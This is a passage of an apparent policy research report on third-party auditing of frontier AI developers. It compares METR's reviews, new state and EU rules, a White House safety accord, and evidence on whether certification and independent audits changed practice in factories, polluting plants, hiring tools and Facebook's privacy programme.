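| Anthropic's sabotage risk report, 2025 | METR | The unredacted report, other internal materials, written answers, interviews with key employees | A review that agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk |
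| Risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, 2026 | METR | The most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and private information on how the companies use and monitor AI | A joint report on the pilot |
| Automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | METR | Five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Two versions of the review |

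METR has had deeper access than most auditors get. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, all four companies let it use the most capable models they had in-house at the time. In the 2025 pilot with Anthropic, and again in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on private evidence, so readers could see where they had to trust METR.

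METR (2026) published both the original and the updated version of that review, with an appendix on the differences between them. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated review described, and said it would publish a further review if other changes materially affected its opinions. Outsiders can compare the versions and see how METR's opinion developed, whereas readers of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate rarely have anything comparable.

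These reviews still depend on the companies' willingness to take part. Anthropic has to commission an outside review of a risk report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if the report both covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. GovAI calls that threshold "a very high bar".

When the requirement does apply, the terms are fairly strong. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see everything except what the company must withhold to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. They can publish criticism of the report and of how Anthropic treated them, as long as they leave out confidential details. But they may receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism could arrive after the company has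 acted. Anthropic says it will try to schedule their review before the board's.

### Illinois and the European code

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to commission an annual independent audit, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers must also implement, publish and annually update a framework covering how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their systems and handle internal governance, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which advised on the bill's wording, calls the audit requirement the foundation of the act.

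The obvious criteria for such an audit are the developer's own framework and the other duties in the act. That would make the voluntary compliance review a legal duty, but the problem of vague or undemanding promises would remain. The act also has rules on auditors' access, record-keeping and publishing results, so outsiders should learn more than they would from a certificate.

On qualifications, the coalition's summary mentions no licence or register for auditors in Illinois. Two other states have started with the auditors instead:

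- California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards for organisations that verify AI companies' claims. AB 1405 creates a register and bars anyone who is not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit.
- Virginia's HB 797 directs a state commission to investigate licensing and recommend legislation, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

A developer preparing for its first Illinois audit could reasonably choose a firm on California's register, even where Illinois does not demand it.

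The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Homewood and colleagues worked from its third draft, which recommended that companies assess whether they will adhere to their frameworks. In the final code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, signatories with the riskiest models assess both the adequacy of their framework and their own adherence to it, normally at least once a year. They can do this without an outside assessor, but they must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, as well as testing the models themselves.

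The code lets a company skip the outside tests in two cases. The first is when the model is similar to, or safer than, one whose risks the company has already assessed as acceptable. The second is when the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception is understandable while there are few evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help the market grow.

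A developer could satisfy the European code by having outsiders assess its model while judging for itself whether it kept its promises. An Illinois audit could give it an outside opinion on those promises but leave the developer as the only one to have assessed the model.

### The White House accord

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord of 29 September 2026 has four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor their models' abilities and alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended), including whether models break into systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator should also assess them, and an independent board committee should receive reports from all of these groups.

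This is a sensible structure, similar to the one banks use, but the companies will hire the auditor before they have finished the rules. According to Stan, the six signatories agreed to hire an external auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place. An auditor hired early can point out when a draft rule is too vague to test, but if they help write the rule, they will later be checking their own work.

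The signatories have agreed to develop common standards together. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that three of them are planning a standards body without government oversight, to launch around the end of the year. This body could decide much faster than ISO what an auditor should check, but it would also let the companies under audit write the criteria. President Trump said AI companies should police themselves, and Basu's (2026) summary of the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* included "police yourselves".

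Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the best-known objection to the accord, arguing that it requires independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so a rule that favoured accredited firms would bring Schellman business.

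The objection is nevertheless right, because as Mascellino describes the terms, a company could hire the consultants who designed its controls, limit them to one product and still say it had an external auditor. Desai also concedes that experience in auditing controls does not by itself qualify a firm to judge a model, which does not help Schellman much, and that technical skill does not qualify a firm to audit governance.

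A strict definition of an auditor could do harm if it came too soon, because requiring accreditation now might exclude METR and similar groups, which know the most about dangerous AI capabilities. Rules on independence do not have this drawback, so the signatories could agree today that an auditor must not have designed the controls, must disclose its other business with the company, and must be free to report an unwelcome finding to the board. They could set qualifications later, once there are enough auditors to choose from.

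Congress might eventually settle the matter. The U.S. House of Representatives' June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has a subtitle on independent verification. The accord also says its measures may one day become law.

### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would place evaluators inside frontier developers and require risk assessments and outside testing. Anthropic had already picked the consulting firm Accenture in September to carry out third-party safety evaluations. *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* (Chen, 2026) describes this as the first step in Amodei's plan to slow AI development.

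An embedded evaluator can observe events that an auditor who visits once a year has to reconstruct. An auditor who arrived months after OpenAI's decision about Astra would find only the minutes, if anyone kept them. An embedded evaluator could hear the arguments that were rejected, ask why a test was cut short, and notice when engineers start using a model before its safeguards are ready. It is also harder for a company to control what an evaluator sees over a whole year than during a two-week audit.

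The main objection is capture, where evaluators come to serve the company they are supposed to examine. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) asks whether auditors can stay independent when the laboratories they grade also pay them. Embedding evaluators in the company adds social pressure to the financial pressure, as Maurice Chiodo warned in the interview with Krywko. The factory study by Short and colleagues gives some reason to worry about both.

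Accenture's other work shows how difficult it can be to find a firm without ties to the developer. Anthropic and Accenture sell a joint product that helps large companies adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so a critical evaluation of Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, and it may keep its evaluators separate from its sales staff. But Anthropic's policy for outside reviewers of its risk reports bars a reviewing organisation from having a financial interest in Anthropic, and it is debatable whether a joint product counts. If Anthropic wanted Accenture's findings to carry the same weight as a review under that policy, it would have to explain why the partnership does not matter.

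The risk of capture is more a reason to change the terms on which evaluators are embedded than to keep them out. An evaluator whom the company can dismiss will be cautious, however good their access. If a government agency or a common fund chose and paid the evaluators, rotated them and received their reports directly, the company could not punish an unwelcome finding. Amodei's proposal could include such terms because it is for legislation. A private contract could also include some of them, such as a fixed term and a right to report to the board, and a customer should ask whether it does.

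### What an ISO audit could contribute

A certification body already does much of the work a compliance review requires, under impartiality rules that another organisation enforces. The table shows how far an ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 audit would serve each purpose in this section.

| Purpose | What the ISO audit offers | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's annual procedural review | Most of the method | The policy's own promises as criteria |
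| The Illinois audit | An independent auditor and evidence about governance | The criteria in the act, and publication of the results |
| The European code's external evaluation | Background on how the company tests | Outsiders' tests of the model |
| The White House accord's external audit | A check on whether controls work, within the scope | Expert judgement of the model's abilities and alignment; often the training work too |

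The accord is where a certificate is most likely to replace a stronger check. Because the accord does not define an auditor, a company could name its existing certification body as its auditor on 31 December and change nothing else. To check whether a company has done this, a customer should ask for the auditor's scope and compare it with the scope statement on the certificate.

A combined audit would be more useful. There is a partial precedent in a joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' body, and AIUC, which Desai describes. It pairs a SOC 2 report with technical tests of AI agents, which the testers repeat every quarter. For a frontier developer, a combined audit would need at least the following:

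1. A scope that covers training, evaluations, internal use and release of the company's most capable models, including tests that partners run.
2. Two sets of criteria: ISO/IEC 42001, and the version of the safety framework in force at the time, translated into controls that outsiders can read.
3. A single collection of evidence. The auditor can check the same release records against both sets of criteria, but should examine every decision about a capability threshold instead of a sample, since there will be few of them.
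4. Tests by an evaluation organisation, which would repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model it tested is the one in use.
5. A separate conclusion on the management system, on compliance with the framework and on the model tests, each signed by the firm that did the work.
6. A short additional review whenever a model approaches a threshold, with the contract already in place.

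An opinion on whether the framework is adequate could accompany these conclusions, but someone other than the auditor should give it. An auditor that has told a company its thresholds are sound will find it awkward to report a year later that following them led to a disaster.

Combining the work saves staff from answering the same questions twice. But several firms may blame each other for a missed problem, and a larger contract gives the lead auditor more to lose by annoying the client. Separate contracts would reduce this conflict of interest but require some extra coordination.

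Another advantage of the ISO system is that failure has a consequence. If a company lists its framework promises as controls in its Statement of Applicability, a broken promise becomes a nonconformity, and in serious cases the company could lose its certificate. A compliance review has no such consequence unless the company has agreed to one in advance. However, the company writes the Statement of Applicability itself, so it could remove a promise it expected to break if it could give the auditor a plausible reason. The auditor should therefore report every framework promise removed from the Statement since the last visit.

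## Whether certification changed practice in other industries

Companies have held certificates for quality, environmental management and worker safety for decades, so researchers can compare injuries or emissions at certified and uncertified sites. ISO/IEC 42001 is too recent to have a comparable record. The older standards are therefore the best guide to whether certification changes what a company does from day to day.

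### Better companies or better practice

Companies choose whether to seek a certificate, and those that do may already have been better run. As an invented example, suppose a group of factories has 9 accidents a year per 1,000 workers before obtaining a safety certificate and 8 afterwards, while similar factories without one have 12 throughout. The certified factories' accident rate fell by 1, or 11%. Comparing only the final rates of 8 and 12 could wrongly suggest that certification prevents a third of accidents, because 3 of the final gap of 4 existed before certification.

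Researchers attribute the other 3 accidents to a selection effect. A buyer looking for a safe supplier can ignore this effect, because a factory with 8 accidents is safer than one with 12 whatever the reason. A government considering compulsory certification has to separate it from the effect of certification itself. If certification cut accidents at uncertified factories by the same 11%, accidents there would fall from 12 to about 10.7, still well above 8. The fall might be smaller, since the managers of those factories never wanted a certificate.

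Difference-in-differences, which subtracts the earlier gap from the later one, removes the selection effect only if the certified factories would have followed the same trend as the rest without certification. If accidents at the uncertified factories had also fallen by 1, from 12 to 11, the apparent benefit would vanish. The starting date also matters, because if the certified factories had cut accidents from 11 to 9 while preparing for the audit, a researcher who began counting at 9 would miss most of the improvement. And a company that applies after an unusually bad year will probably have fewer accidents the next year even if it is never audited.

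### Worker safety

The best evidence of this kind concerns OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work that ISO 45001 has replaced. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records with US government injury data. They matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had seemed about equally likely to seek certification, then compared how injuries changed in each group.

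Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022) reports that workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification to a health and safety management standard. Each additional case of injury or illness was associated with a 21% lower probability of adopting the standard in the next two years, or 36% lower if the case was serious enough to keep someone off work. After certification, the total number of cases fell by an estimated 20% relative to matched workplaces.

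Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, found a less encouraging result in Denmark when they linked a national register of certified workplaces to insurance records of accidents. Two years before certification, workplaces that later became certified already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents than the control group. Three years after certification, the gap was almost the same, at 15%.

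| | Viswanathan and colleagues | Dyreborg and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country and period | United States, 1995–2016 | Denmark, 2010–2018 |
| Certified workplaces | Roughly 300 | 805 |
| Comparison | Matched uncertified workplaces | 12,297 matched uncertified workplaces |
| Main outcome | All recorded injuries and illnesses | Severe accidents |
| Before certification | Fewer cases than comparable workplaces | 14% lower risk |
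| After certification | 20% fewer cases | No further fall |

Chance alone does not easily explain the difference between the two results. If certification had cut severe accidents by another 20%, the Danish adopters' risk would have fallen from 0.86 to about 0.69 times the control group's. It was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.97. The starting figure of 0.86 is also uncertain, so certification may still have had a small benefit.

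The studies may disagree partly because the researchers counted different things. A safety system could prevent many minor injuries and few severe ones. US employers also report their own injuries in the government survey, so a certified employer with a target to meet has some reason to record fewer, though severe accidents are harder to leave out. Dyreborg and colleagues offer another explanation, that the Danish adopters may have made their improvements while preparing for the certificate. In that case the standard changed practice, but the later annual audits added little.

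The American sample is also smaller than its publicity implies. *The Future in Focus*, a podcast from the certification body LRQA, describes data on just over 1,300 certifications from ten such bodies, but BSI's *Prioritizing people* reports that the researchers focused on roughly 300 certified workplaces. The certification bodies had an interest in the result, though they could hardly have influenced the government's injury data. Bureau Veritas, which sells the certificates, wrote in 2022, two years before the Danish study appeared, that the research "eliminates all doubt" about their value.

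Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 certified manufacturers listed on US stock markets. Safety improved more than they would have expected without certification, and the gains were larger in companies with complex and tightly coupled operations, where a fault at one step quickly affects the next. That description fits AI developers, since a small change to a model's instructions can reach millions of users within hours. But Lo and colleagues also found gains in sales growth, productivity and profit. A safety standard might produce all of these gains, but so might a new management team that sought certification while improving the whole company.

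Random selection avoids this problem. ISHN's *Study* reports that Levine, Toffel and Johnson examined workplace inspections that California's safety agency had assigned at random. Injuries fell, and the researchers detected no harm to the companies' performance or profits. This is strong evidence that outsiders who examine a workplace can make it safer. But these outsiders were government inspectors with legal powers, and the companies had neither invited nor paid them.

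### Quality, emissions and information security

In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) compared ISO 9001 adopters with matched non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, but survival is only indirect evidence of how a company works. Some customers buy only from certified suppliers, so a certificate could keep a company in business without improving its products. Owners who expect to close a company soon are also unlikely to pay for an audit. Similarly, if an AI developer wins contracts after certification, that is evidence only that customers value the certificate.

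Studies of ISO 14001 measure more directly the conduct that the standard is supposed to change. Potoski and Prakash (2005) analysed nearly 3,700 facilities regulated under the US Clean Air Act and concluded that certified facilities complied with the law better than they would have without certification. A companion article, *Covenants with weak swords*, examined more than 3,000 major sources of air pollution and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones.

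Both analyses allowed for the facilities' earlier records and tried to correct for their decision to join. These corrections rest on assumptions that the data cannot fully test, since no government database records how determined a plant manager was to clean up. The results still deserve some weight because the standard they concern has weak monitoring and sanctions, which is what "weak sword" in the title refers to. ISO/IEC 42001 relies on the same kind of certification, so if plants cut emissions under ISO 14001, a developer could plausibly improve its practice too.

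Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, cite four studies, published between 2005 and 2015, that found no relationship between adopting ISO 14001 and environmental performance. They suggest that the effect may depend on how much a facility already pollutes. Heavy polluters may seek a certificate to ease public pressure and attract fewer government inspections. This selection effect could make certified facilities look worse than uncertified ones even if the standard helped them a little. An AI developer that seeks its first certificate shortly after an embarrassing incident may have a similar motive.

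Information security is the closest of these fields to AI, but the effect of certification is hardest to measure there. ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to look for security incidents and record them, so it may discover more breaches after certification even if attackers succeed less often. An uncertified company that never checks its logs can truthfully report no breaches. Share prices and profits are easier to obtain than a true count of breaches, but, like business survival, they can improve simply because customers ask for the certificate, even if security does not.

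### Adopting a standard on paper

One reason for the mixed results may be that certified companies apply the same standard very differently. Decoupling means adopting a standard on paper while daily practice stays the same. Boiral (2007) studied nine organisations certified to ISO 14001 and found that people's behaviour differed from what managers said about the system. Each organisation had adapted the standard to its own aims and constraints. Nine cases can show that decoupling happens under certification, but not how common it is.

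Aravind and Christmann (2011) tested whether the quality of ISO 14001 implementation affects facilities' environmental performance. Certified facilities as a whole did not perform significantly better than uncertified ones. According to Ferron Vilchez (2016), facilities with a low level of implementation had invested little time or money in maintaining and updating their systems, and their results did not differ significantly from those of non-adopters. Facilities that implemented the standard well did outperform uncertified ones.

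An average across all certified plants can hide a real effect at some of them. Suppose 30 of 100 certified plants take the standard seriously and cut emissions by 20%, while the other 70 change nothing. The average cut is 6%, which a small study could easily miss. A researcher would then report that certification does not work, even though it had worked at the 30 plants that implemented the standard. However, there is also a selection problem, because the plants that implemented the standard well may have had managers who would have cut emissions without it.

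All 100 plants in this example hold the same certificate, so a customer has to look elsewhere for the difference. A customer of an AI developer could usefully ask how many staff hours went into the management system after the auditors left, which entries in the risk register changed during the year, and which release the company delayed or altered as a result. A company that had decoupled the system from its work would struggle to answer the last question. Its auditor could ask the same questions, and stage 2 of a certification audit exists largely to catch decoupling, but this safeguard depends on the auditor being willing to report it.

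### The Gujarat pollution audits

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat in western India has required certain highly polluting plants to be audited every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

The scheme's rules included many of the protections that people now propose for AI audits. Each audit team had to have four members with technical degrees and be recertified by the regulator every two years. An audit firm could examine the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its right to audit for filing inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At that price, many auditors presumably skipped some of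 the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, persuaded the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants followed new rules and the other 240 kept the old ones. There were four changes:

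- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These back-checks were unannounced, and half of them took place within 10 days of the audit.
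- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants still audited under the old rules. These auditors did not know they might be checked, and the results did not affect their pay. Duflo and colleagues could then compare what the auditors reported with what the colleges measured at the same plants soon afterwards.

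Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look implausible.

| | Old rules | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
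| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old rules, auditors had also reported fewer very low readings than the back-checks found, so some clean plants paid for reports that overstated their pollution. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit cost auditors less than measuring and documenting a very clean plant.

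In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, reports under the new rules were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit. Better auditors therefore do not explain the difference. The same firms measured pollution more honestly when their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant. For AI, this is a reason not to expect too much from training courses and registers of qualified auditors. Auditors have to be competent, but the Gujarat firms were already competent enough to give accurate answers and still often gave inaccurate ones.

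The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary from plant to plant) lower at plants under the new rules than at those under the old rules. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution showed no clear change. The overall reduction is partly due to a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues had reason to think those readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

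Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was above the limit but less than 1.5 times the limit, and in over 70% when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Once the regulator could believe the reports, plants that faced a serious penalty cut their pollution, but those that could expect only a warning letter mostly continued as before.

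The researchers tentatively estimated the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300. They acknowledged that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The experiment also lasted only two years, and back-checkers who stayed in the job longer might start to collude with the auditors.

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, back-checks and pay for accuracy, because every plant under the new rules received all four. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new rules and stayed level elsewhere. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but its timing was not random. Auditors working under the old rules also became more accurate after a back-check at one of their plants, which suggests that the prospect of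 another check mattered too.

Higher pay alone probably didn't cause the change. Doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not measuring at all, while average pay rose by only 21,000 rupees. An auditor who feared no check would therefore have earned more by inventing the figures. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform support one another. If plants can choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency attracts clients even with back-checks. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can secretly pay its assigned auditor. A government or group of customers that copied only the cheapest part could not count on a proportionate share of the benefit.

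### How much carries over to AI developers

The easiest parts to copy would be paying and assigning auditors centrally, for example through a common fund that appoints them. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of fairly similar plants, whereas only a few organisations can judge a frontier model. Even with only three qualified auditors, drawing one by lot would prevent the developer from choosing its own. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, as they would at an AI developer.

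The benefit could be larger than the 8% difference that Short and colleagues found in factory audits, because most of those factories could not choose a lenient auditor, while Gujarat's plants could, as AI developers can. The risk of losing their licence was not enough to make Gujarat's auditors report honestly, and certification bodies face a similar risk of losing their accreditation.

Back-checks would be harder to copy but might matter more. Accreditation bodies already watch certification auditors at work, but auditors will be careful when they know they are being watched, and the assessor does not return later to collect the evidence again. In a Gujarat-style check of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, a second auditor would arrive unannounced, pull the same release records and interview the same engineers. If the first auditor reported that all eight sampled releases had prior approval and the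 second found that two did not, someone would have to explain the discrepancy.

Paying auditors according to how closely their findings agree with a second auditor's works for facts, such as whether an approval came before a release. It works less well for judgements, such as whether a risk assessment was valid, because two honest auditors may disagree and the payment would encourage both to choose the safest-sounding answer. Tests of a model fall somewhere in between. A second evaluator can repeat them only if the developer has kept the same version of the model, with the same instructions and filters, and unlike a chimney, that version may no longer be there after 10 days.

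Gujarat's auditors also measured plants against a legal limit, and a regulator could shut a plant down. ISO/IEC 42001 provides neither a legal limit nor a regulator, and the usual penalty for a serious failure is the loss of a voluntary certificate. If developers respond to penalties as the plants did, making audits more honest would change their conduct mainly where a bad report would bring a heavy penalty. Modest violations in Gujarat remained almost unchanged, and for a dangerous model, a modest violation might be one skipped safety test.

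Injuries and emissions are also common enough to count, while disasters caused by AI may be too rare. Suppose ten frontier developers each have a 1 in 50 chance of causing a disaster in any year, and certification would cut that to 1 in 100. Over five years, the chance that none of the ten causes a disaster is about 36% without certification (0.98 to the power of 50) and about 61% with it. Five years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence even of a benefit this large. Dyreborg and colleagues had nine years of accident data and 805 certified workplaces, and their estimate was still fairly imprecise.

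Researchers who want to know whether audits change AI developers will therefore have to count something more frequent than disasters, such as releases without a required review, alerts that nobody answered in time, or audit findings that recur a year later. Because there are so few developers, they could assign the checks at random within each company rather than between companies. For example, a developer could tell half its product teams that outsiders will back-check one release in five, then have the outsiders secretly examine releases from all the teams. Fewer skipped reviews among the teams that were told would show that the prospect of a check had changed what people did. The researchers would still have to argue that fewer skipped reviews make a disaster less likely, whereas researchers in Gujarat could measure the pollution itself.

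## Whether audits have changed practice at technology and AI companies

No published study seems to have measured whether companies behave differently, or have fewer incidents, after obtaining ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Existing research covers other benefits. *CORTEX* cites two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations implemented the standard. But, as with the older standards, customer trust is weak evidence of better practice, and an organisation can implement the standard without hiring an auditor.

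*TVS Sidekick*, a case study of TVS SCS UK, reports that the company planned regular interviews with staff to learn how its AI assistant could best support different jobs. The interviews could show whether staff find the assistant useful. To learn whether the management system prevents mistakes, the company would also have to count them, ideally starting before it adopted the standard.

No company has yet held a certificate for a full three-year cycle. The closest evidence comes from other outside examinations of technology companies, under a city law, a privacy settlement, a European regulation and voluntary arrangements. Nobody assigned these examinations at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did, so it is easier to say what happened after each one than what it caused.

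### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first place in the world to require independent audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to replace or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

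The main figure in such an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 men and 42 women, the impact ratio for women is 42% divided by 50%, or 0.84. US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't set a minimum.

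*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) found that few employers had published audits or notices. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for these documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit report.

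Outsiders cannot tell how many of the others broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its tool. An employer that gives a software tool's score more weight than any other criterion needs an audit, while another using the same software may not if it gives the score slightly less weight. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that the absence of a report does not show that one was required. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

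Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But Wright and colleagues report that auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) said many of the tools on sale, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish it. One employer published ratios below 0.8 for two groups, then removed the report and did not reply when the researchers asked about it.

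An employer with a bad audit result has a reason to hide it. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination lawsuit that used the published audit as evidence could cost much more. A lawyer might reasonably advise the employer to risk the fine.

Problems can stay hidden even when an audit is published. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for all available audits up to November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so readers could compare the two only if someone had saved a copy of the old one.

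Gerchick and colleagues also showed that missing applicant data could often hide a ratio below 0.8. In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex and the tool advanced 10 of them. If all 50 were women, the tool would have selected 52 of 150 women, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.69. This is the worst case, but a reader could not detect it from the published figure.

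Auditors also had limited access. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically sees the vendor's training data or the tool's inner workings. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let the auditor decide how to gain access and what evidence to collect. The rules also do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. This discretion is useful to an honest auditor but also leaves room for lenient audits.

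### An audit of the enforcement

The department that enforces Local Law 144 relied mainly on complaints, and many of these never reached it. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% went to the wrong place.

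The Comptroller's staff also reviewed 32 companies' published audits that the department had already checked. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so it probably missed problems at other companies too.

The department accepted most of the recommendations and agreed to train staff, route complaints properly, and interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. No employer is known to have responded to an audit as clearly, although the department has only promised these changes. The Comptroller had advantages over the employers' auditors, because the department could not choose its auditor or suppress the report.

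Enforcement may now be getting stricter. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a note from November, the law firm WilmerHale describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new division for research and data analysis. The firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

Wright and colleagues conclude that null compliance makes it impossible to tell whether discrimination has fallen, risen or become harder to observe under the law. They did find one employer that had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York to comply with the law, but still used them elsewhere.

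### Facebook's assessments before and after 2019

The closest precedent for a management-system audit of a very large technology company is probably the series of privacy assessments at Facebook. Facebook agreed to them in a 2011 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had accused it of deceiving users about privacy. The final order of July 2012 required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have it independently assessed, according to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause*.

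The accounting firm PwC carried out the assessments. Letters published by EPIC (2018), an American privacy group, describe a programme of nine assertions supported by 61 controls, a structure that resembles an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. The Daily Herald reported that PwC was to check only adherence to the settlement, not to privacy law in general.

PwC gave Facebook three favourable verdicts, the first in a 2013 report that also included a warning, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*. PwC warned that Facebook required makers of phones and other devices to pass a certification process before they could use its data, but had provided little evidence that it checked the device makers' claims.

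The 2017 assessment also found the privacy controls effective, although Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained a huge amount of user data. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reported that PwC's next assessment, in 2019, was much more critical. By then the scandal was public and the FTC had investigated. PwC may have become more careful because others were watching, or it may have found new problems. Either way, the earlier assessments had not prompted Facebook to prevent the scandal.

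Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC included a $5 billion penalty and stricter terms for the assessor. Facebook still chose the assessor, but needed the FTC's approval. JD Supra reports that the assessor could not base its conclusions on management's assertions and had to meet with a new privacy committee of the board without management present. The committee could dismiss the assessor only with the FTC's approval.

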